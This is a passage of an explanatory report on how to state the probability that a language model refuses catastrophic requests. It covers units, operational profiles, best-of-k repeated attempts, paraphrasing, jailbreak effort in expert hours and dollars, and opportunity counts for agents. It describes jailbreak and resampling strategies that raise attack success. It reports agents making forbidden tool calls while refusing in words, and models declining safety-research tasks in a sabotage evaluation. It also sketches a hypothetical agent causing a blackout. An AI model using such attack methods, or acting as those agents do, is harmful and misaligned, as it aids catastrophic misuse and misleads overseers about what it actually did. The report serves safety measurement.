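# Choosing the unit and reference distribution for a probability that a model refuses catastrophic acts

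## What a refusal probability has to specify

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests. The most concerning are requests for help with catastrophic acts, such as making a biological weapon or bringing down a national power grid. Many of these models also run as agents, which call software tools, execute code and send messages for long stretches with little supervision, and an agent could commit a catastrophic act itself. Nobody can test every input a model might receive, and its output for a single input varies between runs, so claims about its safety are often stated as probabilities. A developer might report, for example, that a model refuses 99.99% of the time.

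A refusal probability has no definite meaning until the developer specifies four things. The *failure* is the model committing the catastrophic act or giving the catastrophic help. The *unit* is what the denominator counts, such as queries, conversations, agent runs, attackers or whole deployments. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of inputs and situations over which the probability is an average. The *horizon* is the number of units, or the length of time, that the claim covers.

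Reliability engineers arrived at nearly the same list long before language models existed. Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines *reliability* (2015) as the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given interval and under given conditions. According to a note to the entry, engineers should always state the units of the interval, which may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, named failure, time and environment as the key elements, and suggested measuring time for an algorithm by the number of calls to it. In these definitions, "time" sets both the unit to count and how long to count it. This distinction matters little for a pump, but a year of a chat service may hold a billion queries and only a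 hundred people who mean harm, so the unit and horizon must be stated separately.

People often leave out the unit. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, observe that people who record AI incidents rarely record the exposure, such as miles, task-hours or tool calls, and that a count of incidents without exposure is not a rate.

### Help given and acts committed

A refusal probability can concern two different situations. In the first, a person asks the model for catastrophic help. The failure is in what the model writes, and a person, a rule or another model has to judge whether the answer amounts to real help. In the second, an agent has the means to commit a catastrophic act, such as credentials or access to a tool. The failure is an event outside the conversation, such as a command that runs, and it can happen without anyone asking for it. Requests are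 easy to count because someone has to make them, but it is much harder to count the times an agent could have committed a catastrophic act and did not.

In both situations, refusal means that no failure occurred when someone asked for the act or the circumstances allowed it. This differs from *verbal refusal*, the sentence in which a model declines. The two often occur together, and most safety tests of chat models have relied on that, but several groups have now measured how often one occurs without the other.

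Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six frontier models mock tools for work in six regulated fields and then pressed them to do forbidden things, such as pulling patients' records. They scored the tool calls and the closing text message separately. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 declined in words in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. A prompt that stressed authorisation and privacy made this less common, but 219 runs across the six models still combined a refusal in words with an attempted forbidden call. In some of these runs, the model may have made the call, looked at the result and then declined to pass it on. That is a partial success with patient data, but if the call itself were the catastrophic act, refusing afterwards would not prevent it.

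The gap also appears between separate runs. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models requests with the same harmful intent, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run. The prompts with tools named the tools, so some of the difference may come from wording. Neither experiment involved catastrophic acts, and their percentages should not be applied to such acts. But for catastrophic acts too, testing what a model says is not enough by itself to support a claim about what it does.

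Counting only actions has the opposite defect, because it misses harm done in text. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages, along with harmful requests that pointed to a relevant page. About a third of the models' tool calls came with a written refusal. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of the requests, but it answered most of the rest harmfully from memory. Its measured rate of harm was 7.8% when only harm that followed a tool call counted, and 67.2% when all harmful responses did. The definition of failure therefore has to cover every channel through which the model could do the damage.

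A refusal probability also has to specify how to count replies that neither comply nor refuse. For example, a model may say that it has no suitable tool and then describe how to carry out the act. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such replies as non-refusals because they contain no objection to the harm, which is sensible for a study of refusal behaviour. For a claim about failures, however, the classification should depend on what the reply contains. The description might itself be catastrophic help, whereas a reply that only says the tool is missing is not a failure, though it is poor evidence of what the model would do if it had the tool.

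### Failure on demand

With the failure settled, the probability follows from two ingredients. Engineers call each occasion on which a system has to respond a *demand*, and they call the distribution of demands in actual use the system's *operational profile*. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the standard formula, in which one adds up the frequencies of all the demands on which the system fails. Zhao writes it for a program with one fixed response to each input, so that every input counts as either 0 or 1. A language model samples its output and may refuse a prompt on Monday that it obeys on Tuesday. The 0 or 1 therefore gives way to a *per-input failure probability*, the chance that one fixed input produces a failure when the model answers once:

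p = Σₓ P(x) · q(x)

P(x) is the frequency of input x, and q(x) is the probability of failure on that input. The sum of P(x)q(x) over all inputs is p, the probability of failure on the next input drawn from P, and 1 − p is the probability of no failure. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) interprets p in the equivalent formula for image classifiers as the share of failures in an endless series of inputs drawn independently from P.

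*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software failures occur by chance because the inputs arrive by chance. This answers some engineers' objection that probability doesn't apply to software, since a program with a fixed flaw that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Language models add a second source of chance by sampling their outputs. The formula represents sampling with q and the arrival of inputs with P.

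Nobody can list every possible input, so in practice assessors sort inputs into groups of similar difficulty and estimate one failure probability per group. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for workflows of several cooperating models, and estimates how often each group occurs from a log of past use. It defines a demand as one complete input to the workflow, which in its case study is one chemical substance. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that for software with memory, an "input" may be the entire sequence of interactions in a task, or everything since the last restart. The formula works equally well whether x is a single message, a conversation or a week of an agent's work, but it gives a different p for each, and the mathematics doesn't determine which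 x to use.

Because of the weighting by frequency, the number of flaws in a model is also a poor guide to p. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in about 5,000 years of running. A hundred such faults together add 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 from a single fault that surfaces every five years.

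### Whose use, and under what conditions

The probability p is therefore never a property of the model alone. Zhao's central thesis is that reliability holds for specified users and conditions of use. Two people can run the same program and face different probabilities of failure because one of them more often sends it inputs on which it fails. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao points to an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a user's work resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would be right about 87% of the time. With those proportions reversed, it would be right about 59% of the time.

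Zhao illustrates a properly stated claim with a customer-support model. Each demand is one conversation about a billing dispute, which ends when the model answers, staff take over, the customer abandons it or it reaches a length limit. The model fails if it gives materially wrong advice, discloses private account details or falsely reports that the dispute is resolved. The claim applies to a named customer population and service version, and it expires after a set period or a material change. The operator accepts the service only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail. (The numbers are hypothetical.) The claim specifies the failure, unit and reference distribution very well, but it does not give the probability of a whole year without a failure, because the period of validity only limits how long one may rely on the per-conversation figure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou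 and colleagues instead include the horizon in their definition, which is the probability of operating without failure over a stated number of future tasks.

Zhao is careful about extending this framework to catastrophic misuse. A low average failure probability does not by itself establish safety or security, since attackers choose their inputs in response to the defences they meet and need not follow any profile of ordinary use. For agents, Zhao suggests that the unit may have to be a complete mission and that assessors must examine intermediate actions as well as the final answer, but leaves a full treatment to further research. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested its framework as a whole. Even without such a test, a claim has to name its users and conditions, because otherwise P is undefined, and therefore so is p.

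### Per demand and per hour

Some systems do not receive separate demands, so IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes demand mode from continuous mode. A safety function in demand mode acts only when something calls for it. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reprints the IEC's explanation, gives anti-lock brakes and protection systems in chemical plants as examples. A function in continuous mode keeps the equipment in a safe state all the time, as burner controls and fly-by-wire systems do. If it fails dangerously, a hazard follows unless another safeguard intervenes.

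For functions that face at most about one demand a year, the standard limits the probability of dangerous failure per demand. For functions that face more demands or run continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. At the strictest level, the ceilings are one dangerous failure per 10,000 demands and one per 100 million hours. These are roughly equal for a function that faces one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours and 10,000 years is therefore about 88 million hours.

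Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, relate the two measures by the equation hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand. In their example of a safety valve in a gas flare system, the figures amount to a limit of one valve failure per hundred years. With two demands a year, the valve may fail on 1 demand in 200. With twenty demands a year, it may fail on only 1 in 2,000, although the limit per hour is the same. Calculating how often failures will happen therefore requires the demand rate as well as the probability of failure per demand.

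A chat model that receives requests for catastrophic help fits demand mode fairly well, because refusing is the safety function and each such request is a demand on it. An agent with standing access to dangerous tools is closer to continuous mode. It may be able to carry out a catastrophic act at any moment while it works, so failures per hour of operation may describe it better than failures per request.

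The analogy does not justify quoting the standard's safety levels for a language model. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard's average "probability of dangerous failure on demand" is strictly a measure of unavailability, the share of time a safety function cannot act. Software that restarts between widely spaced demands is always available, so it scores zero on that measure however often it gives the wrong response, whereas the p in the formula above counts wrong responses.

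### An invented example

In a hypothetical deployment, a chat model answers 1 billion queries in a year, and 1,000 of them ask for help with a catastrophic act. These come from 100 attackers, where an attacker is one person or group pursuing one harmful goal. Each attacker makes 10 attempts, five in each of two conversations. The model has a 1% chance of complying with each of these requests, independently of the others, and it never fails on any other query.

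| Unit | Number in the year | Calculation | Probability of failure | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, of any kind | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.999999% |
| Request for catastrophic help | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| Conversation with such requests | 200 | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| Attacker | 100 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| The whole year's deployment | 1 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ | 99.996% | 0.004% |

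The top row applies the formula for failure on demand to two groups of input. Requests for catastrophic help have a frequency of one in a million and a per-input failure probability of 0.01, and all other inputs contribute nothing, so p is 0.000001 × 0.01. If the reference distribution contains only the catastrophic requests, the same formula gives the 1% in the second row. The other three rows give the chance of at least one failure in a series. An attacker fails only if the model refuses all ten attempts, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so the attacker's chance of success is 0.096. This calculation uses the example's assumption that failures are independent, and failures with a shared cause would change these three rows.

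All five figures are true of the same model in the same year. A developer could accurately publish either the first or the last, although one is a hundred million times the other. Most of that difference comes from the denominators, which fall from a billion to a hundred across the rows, while the number of bad events hardly changes. On average, the model gives catastrophic help 10 times in the year, or about once every five weeks. These failures occur in an average of 9.8 different conversations and help 9.6 different attackers.

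The bottom row gives the probability of at least one failure, which depends heavily on the time period covered. In one day the model would receive about three requests for catastrophic help, and this probability would be 3%.

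## Choosing the unit when people ask for catastrophic help

When people ask a chat model for catastrophic help, a developer can calculate the probability of failure per query, per conversation or per attacker. In the invented example, these probabilities were 1%, 4.9% and 9.6%. The right one to quote depends on the decision it has to inform.

### Queries, conversations and attackers

A query is one input and one answer. To measure failures per query, a tester sends the model a fixed set of requests, has a judge label each answer, and divides the number of failures by the number of answers. This measure is useful for choosing between two versions of a model, because the tester can send both the same requests under the same settings. However, it doesn't account for who sent the requests. In the example, 1% means ten failures in 1,000 requests, which could help ten attackers once each or one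 attacker ten times.

A conversation runs from its first message until the user starts again with an empty chat. Each message and answer becomes part of the next input, so the chance of failure can change from turn to turn. If qₜ is the chance that the model fails at turn t, given everything in the conversation so far and no earlier failure, then over n turns

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

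The example sets every qₜ to 1%. Real values are harder to obtain because they depend on how the user responds to each answer, so a tester has to recruit or imitate users. Failures per conversation are a good measure for safeguards that act on a whole conversation, such as a monitor that ends a suspicious chat. But an attacker who is refused can open another chat. If the developer in the example allowed only one catastrophic request per conversation, failures per conversation would fall from 4.9% to 1%, and an attacker who opened ten conversations would still have a 9.6% chance of success.

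Counting attackers avoids this problem, because the unit covers every conversation an attacker opens. It suits decisions about whether to release a model, since the harm depends on whether someone who wants the help eventually gets it. It also reflects the effect of safeguards that act between requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists detecting and banning malicious users among these. If the operator in the example banned every attacker after five requests, and nobody could open a second account, an attacker's chance of success would fall from 9.6% to 4.9%. The failure rate per request would stay at 1%, so a developer who measured only that rate would see no benefit from the bans.

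The per-attacker figure depends on how much help counts as success. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies distinguishes a single bad answer from a harmful project that takes many interactions with the model. Suppose an attacker in the example needs three catastrophic answers instead of one. With ten independent attempts at 1% each, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.011%, or roughly 1 in 9,000. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to get round a model's refusals, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests. With a reliable universal jailbreak, the second and third answers would be hardly more difficult to get than the first. Anyone reporting a per-attacker figure therefore has to specify whether success means one harmful answer or enough of them to carry out the project.

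### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attacker sends the same input repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. If nothing else about the service changes, the answers are independent draws with the same per-input failure probability q. From the attacker's side, q is the *one-shot success* probability. The model refuses one attempt with probability 1 − q, and refuses k attempts in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The attacker's *best-of-k success*, the chance that at least one of the k attempts works, is therefore

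1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

While k × q is much smaller than 1, the chance of success is about k × q, so ten times as many attempts give almost ten times the chance. Growth slows as the chance approaches 100%. An attacker needs about 0.69/q attempts for an even chance and about 3/q for a 95% chance. When q is 1%, the exact numbers are 69 and 299.

| One-shot success | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
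|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The bottom row describes a model that refuses 99.99% of the time. That is strong protection against someone who tries once, but the model will probably fail at least once against someone who runs a script 10,000 times, unless the provider notices and cuts them off.

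The formula applies to one fixed input, but testers usually report an average over many, and that average alone does not determine best-of-k success. Suppose 100 different requests have an average one-shot success rate of 1%. If each request has a 1% chance of success, sending every request 100 times will succeed at least once for about 63 of them. If the model always complies with one request and never with the other 99, the average is still 1%, but sending every request 100 times will succeed for only one. Averaged over a set of inputs, best-of-k success never exceeds the value the formula gives for the average q, and for more than one attempt it equals that value only if every input has the same q.

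This matters for the example, which assumes every request has the same 1% chance of working. If one attacker's request always worked and the other 99 attackers' requests never did, the model would still fail ten times in the year, but only 1% of attackers would succeed instead of 9.6%. To predict how a model fares against persistent attackers, a developer needs to know both the average of q and how q varies between inputs.

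### What happens when testers ask again

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. A researcher can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts per goal.

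The main example in an analysis led by Microsoft researchers is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B-Chat, an older open-weight model. The reported success rates were 0.89 and 0.31. For the method with the higher rate, the original researchers drew 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful. For the other method, they drew one answer per request. Even if a request has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on a single attempt, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore can't establish which method is more effective.

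Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, using 100 requests and 49 answers to each request at each setting. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, so the average hardly changed but more requests could succeed if the attacker kept trying.

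In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. This is good evidence that plain repetition can match elaborate methods when researchers allow about 50 attempts, though the two studies used different judges. It is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because the temperature was 2.0, well above usual settings, and some of the supposedly harmful prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

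In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary temperature of 1.0 and many more samples. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, with no jailbreak added. For each query they took one *greedy* output, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and 10,000 random samples.

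| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Models that look almost equally safe on the greedy test differ greatly under repetition. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are 1.3 percentage points apart in the first column and 56 points apart in the second. Repetition also changed rankings. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per query. Someone choosing the safer of these two models would first have to decide how persistent the attackers are likely to be.

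The gap between 1.6% and 74.0% reflects the switch from greedy output to random sampling as well as the increase from one attempt to many. Over 10,000 samples, even a rare mistake by the judge can also make a safe query look unsafe. The figures show how far one-shot and repeated results can diverge, but they come from small models answering ordinary harmful queries, so they don't provide rates for catastrophic requests to a leading commercial model.

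### Changing the words

Attackers can also reword a request, which may help them far more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each query, without trying to trick the target model. They estimated the per-input failure probability of each version using importance sampling, which measures rare failures with fewer samples. Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

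An attacker who sent that original query 25 times would have about 3 chances in a million of success, while one who used the same number of attempts to send each paraphrase once would have at least a 28% chance. Best-of-k success for a fixed list of different wordings is 1 minus the product of their separate refusal probabilities, so one wording that the model is less likely to refuse can account for most of the attacker's chance of success. Even an accurate measurement of q for one wording is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's chance of reaching a goal.

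Angell and colleagues could test only 309 of the 313 queries in this way, because Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four biosecurity queries, which were among the most relevant to catastrophic misuse. Models may be less sensitive to wording on such requests, which developers have worked hardest to make models refuse, but this experiment doesn't settle whether they are.

Many jailbreak methods adjust each attempt in response to earlier refusals. Best-of-k with a fixed q does not describe these methods, and the number of attempts alone does not describe the attacker's effort. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model. A method that repeatedly revises the request succeeded on 64% of them, using five parallel searches and up to 25 answers per request. A method that uses a fixed fictional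 scenario succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. When each method was allowed up to five answers per request, which limited the revising method to a single search, the revising method succeeded on 16% of requests and the fictional scenario on 66%.

The second test changed both the number of answers and the number of searches, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance. Still, the reversal is large, and it means that "five attempts" does not fully describe a budget, because five separate starting points and five revisions of one starting point can give different results.

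The same study sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 unchanged requests, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open-weight models. For half the requests, an automated judge rated at least one answer as specific and convincing help, while no request got such an answer when the model answered each one only once. An informal check by hand lowered the share from half to about 42%. Along with the results of Angell and colleagues, this suggests that repeating a request can get harmful help at ordinary temperatures as well as extreme ones, at least from small models.

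### Effort as the unit

Some testers measure how many expert hours or dollars it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. This is useful when every attack eventually succeeds, because the success rate is then 100% for weak and strong safeguards alike.

The UK government's AI Security Institute said in its trends report that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It therefore compares models by how long its experts take to find a jailbreak that makes the model answer a high proportion of forbidden requests. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months apart from it. These times measure how long experts need to find a reliable method, so they are not comparable with the number of attempts needed to get one harmful answer.

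The hours also depend heavily on the subject and the kind of access. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, contrasted 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The institute says that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals with few resources and switch off any separate monitors. Anyone who reports a figure such as "seven expert hours" should therefore state the harm, the form of access and the version tested.

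More recent results come from several testers, who use different measures. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks reported to it.

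FAR.AI, a research organisation, uses dollars as its unit. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol need not contradict the institute's, because the institute tested the model before launch, OpenAI then mitigated the attacks the institute had reported, and the two teams may have had different skills and access.

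In September, OpenAI described its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external attempts to break it. "More robust" could mean fewer harmful answers per request or more hours of work per jailbreak, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other. For example, it might refuse more of a fixed set of requests while experts still need only a few hours to find a jailbreak.

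Effort figures are less certain than they look. If every hour of work had the same chance of success, a single success after 7 hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere between about 2 hours and about 280. "None found below $14,000" is only a lower limit for the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and another team might find a cheaper one. Effort also depends on which attacks are already public. In the institute's comparison, the 10-minute result came from an expert applying a public vulnerability, whereas the 7-hour result required a new method. If someone published that method, other attackers could use it, and the time needed to attack the second model could drop sharply without any change to the model.

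Expert hours are also a poor guide to what unskilled attackers can do. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate real risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

To turn effort into a probability, a developer has to assume how long attackers are willing to work. Suppose all 100 attackers in the example are experts, and 90 would spend one hour, nine would spend five hours and one would spend forty. A safeguard that takes 10 minutes to defeat would stop none of them, while one that takes 7 hours would stop 99. The second safeguard takes about 40 times as much effort to defeat, and it reduces the number of successful attackers from 100 to one. If ten attackers would spend forty hours, the same improvement would reduce the number only from 100 to ten.

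### Cheap comparisons and realistic attackers

The per-query unit is practical because it requires no theory about attackers and a developer can run the test automatically on every new version of a model. Asking each of Angell and colleagues' 313 queries once requires 313 answers, whereas their repeated test required 3.13 million per model. A per-query test is also easier to repeat identically than expert testing, because experts learn from each round.

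The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, follows the per-query approach. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes 264 harmful prompts that testers send to each model, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Each prompt is a single exchange with no conversation history, and testers don't adjust it after a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of answers to the rewritten prompts that break the benchmark's rules. Its denominator is the number of answers, whereas most of the research that Chouldechova and colleagues examined uses the number of goals.

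Across eight open-weight models, the share of rule-breaking answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. For indiscriminate weapons, the category closest to catastrophic misuse, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. Maple and colleagues caution against treating these rates as precise because the automated judge makes errors. But the paired design is well suited to comparing the two conditions, since the same judge assesses the same underlying requests in each. A developer could use the same design to check whether an update had weakened a model's refusals.

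A model can earn the benchmark's highest grade only if it breaks the rules in no more than 0.1% of answers. That threshold applies to single attempts. If every input had a failure probability of exactly 0.1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would still have a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The percentages make it easy for a buyer to misread the top grade as a 99.9% chance of stopping a determined attacker, although the benchmark's design does not encourage that reading.

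Even for tracking changes between versions, one answer per prompt has limits. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the label based on multiple samples 92.5% of the time. A developer who finds that a prompt has switched from refusal to compliance after an update should therefore rerun it before blaming the update. The overall failure rate is less sensitive to this noise, because random switches in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

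Larsen's results also show why a label that suits regression testing can be unsuitable for estimating risk. The study counts a prompt as stable if at least 16 of its 20 answers have the same label, so a prompt that the model refused 16 times and obeyed 4 times would count as stable. If its failure probability really were 20%, an attacker would have an 89% chance of success within ten attempts. Answers to copyright requests were the least stable, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm counted as unstable, so refusals may be steadier where the boundary is clear, as it is for most catastrophic requests. But 20 answers are too few to detect a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, which matters if an attacker is prepared to try 1,000 times.

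The per-attacker figure depends on assumptions about attackers' budget and skill. At the example's 1% per request, it is 1% if each attacker makes one attempt, 9.6% if each makes ten, and 63% if each makes a hundred. A developer could therefore assume a small budget to get a flattering result. The per-query figure avoids this problem when used to compare models, but using it to describe the risk from attackers means assuming that each one tries once and gives up. Of the three budgets, that is the least realistic for anyone seriously attempting a catastrophic act.

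A developer can answer the objection by publishing results for a range of budgets. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of goals achieved against the number of attempts, and reporting the number of separate searches, the stopping rules and any other models the attacker used. Readers can then find the point on the curve that matches the attackers they are concerned about. For skilled attackers who devise new methods, expert hours can serve as the budget, provided the developer also states what the experts knew and what access they had.

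A developer can calculate both kinds of figure from the same tests if it records each attempt separately, with its input, settings, answer and goal. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. A developer that saves only the final percentage cannot recalculate it for a more persistent attacker.

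## Choosing the unit when an agent could commit the act itself

When an agent commits a catastrophic act itself, there may be no harmful requests or attackers to count. A developer can count actions, episodes or opportunities instead. An *action* is a single step, such as a command or a tool call. An *episode* is one agent run, from its start to its reset. An *opportunity* is a situation in which the agent could have committed the act, as judged by a stated rule.

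### One act, three rates

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software. In a year, the agent completes 10,000 episodes of 200 actions each. In 20 of those episodes, it comes across working credentials for a power grid's control system, which give it one real opportunity per episode to cause a blackout. It causes one blackout that year.

| Unit | Number in the year | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
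| Action | 2,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 million |
| Episode | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Opportunity | 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

The per-action rate helps in planning a monitor that checks every action. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 10,000, it would raise about 200 false alarms for the one real act. The per-episode rate gives a forecast for next year, provided the work stays the same. Only the per-opportunity rate describes how the agent behaves when it could actually cause a blackout. It is related to the per-episode rate by

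failures per episode = opportunities per episode × failures per opportunity

In the example, this is 1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000. The equation has the same form as the hazard-rate equation for safety valves.

The company could halve the per-episode rate by keeping credentials away from the agent half the time, or by training it to misuse them half as often. The difference matters when the work changes. If the agent moved to a job where every episode involved the credentials, last year's per-episode rate would predict one blackout in 10,000 episodes, while the per-opportunity rate would predict 500. The forecast of 500 is very rough because it is based on one act in 20 opportunities. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 800 to about 1 in 4, though even the low end would mean about 13 blackouts.

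In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the task as their unit, which is close to an episode. They measure an agent's compliance as the share of tasks in which an automated judge finds no broken rule, such as a ban on destructive operations. A task with ten violations therefore counts the same as a task with one. They measure severity separately, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that behaved well in 99% of tasks and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% would score 0.99. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide such rare catastrophes. The denominator of their violation rate includes every task, whether or not the agent had a chance to do serious damage in it.

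### What counts as an opportunity

Engineers in the nuclear industry faced the problem of counting opportunities decades ago, when they developed human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators make mistakes. They define the probability of human error as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. This definition is easy to apply to a step in a written procedure. If operators have to close a valve 1,000 times and forget three times, the probability is 0.3%.

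The denominator is much harder to find for an act that no procedure calls for, such as switching off a pump that should stay on. An operator could do that at any moment of a shift. Plant records don't list the moments when someone could have done it and didn't, and they often omit mistakes that someone quickly corrected. Analysts therefore rely heavily on simulators, where they can put many crews in the same situation and count each crew.

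A catastrophic act by an agent resembles switching off the pump, so the agent's developer needs a rule for which situations to count. The table gives three possible rules, from broadest to narrowest. Its figures assume that the agent in the example recognised what it could do with the credentials in 10 of the 20 episodes. They also assume that a blackout would have helped with its task in four of those 10, perhaps by forcing a restart it needed, and that the one blackout happened in one of those four.

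| Rule | The act was... | Opportunities | Rate | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | technically possible | 20 | 1 in 20 | Permissions, network settings and logs |
| Recognised | possible, and the model recognised that it was | 10 | 1 in 10 | The model's written reasoning, and experiments on what it had noticed |
| Useful | possible, recognised, and helpful for the task or another goal the model was pursuing | 4 | 1 in 4 | The model's goals, and whether the act would have advanced them |

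Under the "possible" rule, an assessor can check each opening by trying the act in a copy of the agent's environment. But the rule includes openings the agent never recognised, so a low rate may partly reflect inattention. A more capable model might recognise all 20 openings. If it still acted on one in ten of those it recognised, it would cause two blackouts a year instead of one, though it would be no more willing to cause them.

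The developer also has to decide when an opportunity begins and ends. If the credentials in the example stay usable for 50 actions, counting each action as an opportunity gives 1,000 opportunities and a rate of 1 in 1,000. A workable convention is that an opportunity begins when the last necessary condition is in place and ends when a condition lapses or the episode finishes.

Runs in which the model declines the job need separate treatment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to engage with the research. A model that declines the work at the start never has a chance to sabotage it, so counting that run as an opportunity resisted would make the model look more trustworthy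 than the evidence allows.

### Finding out what the model recognised

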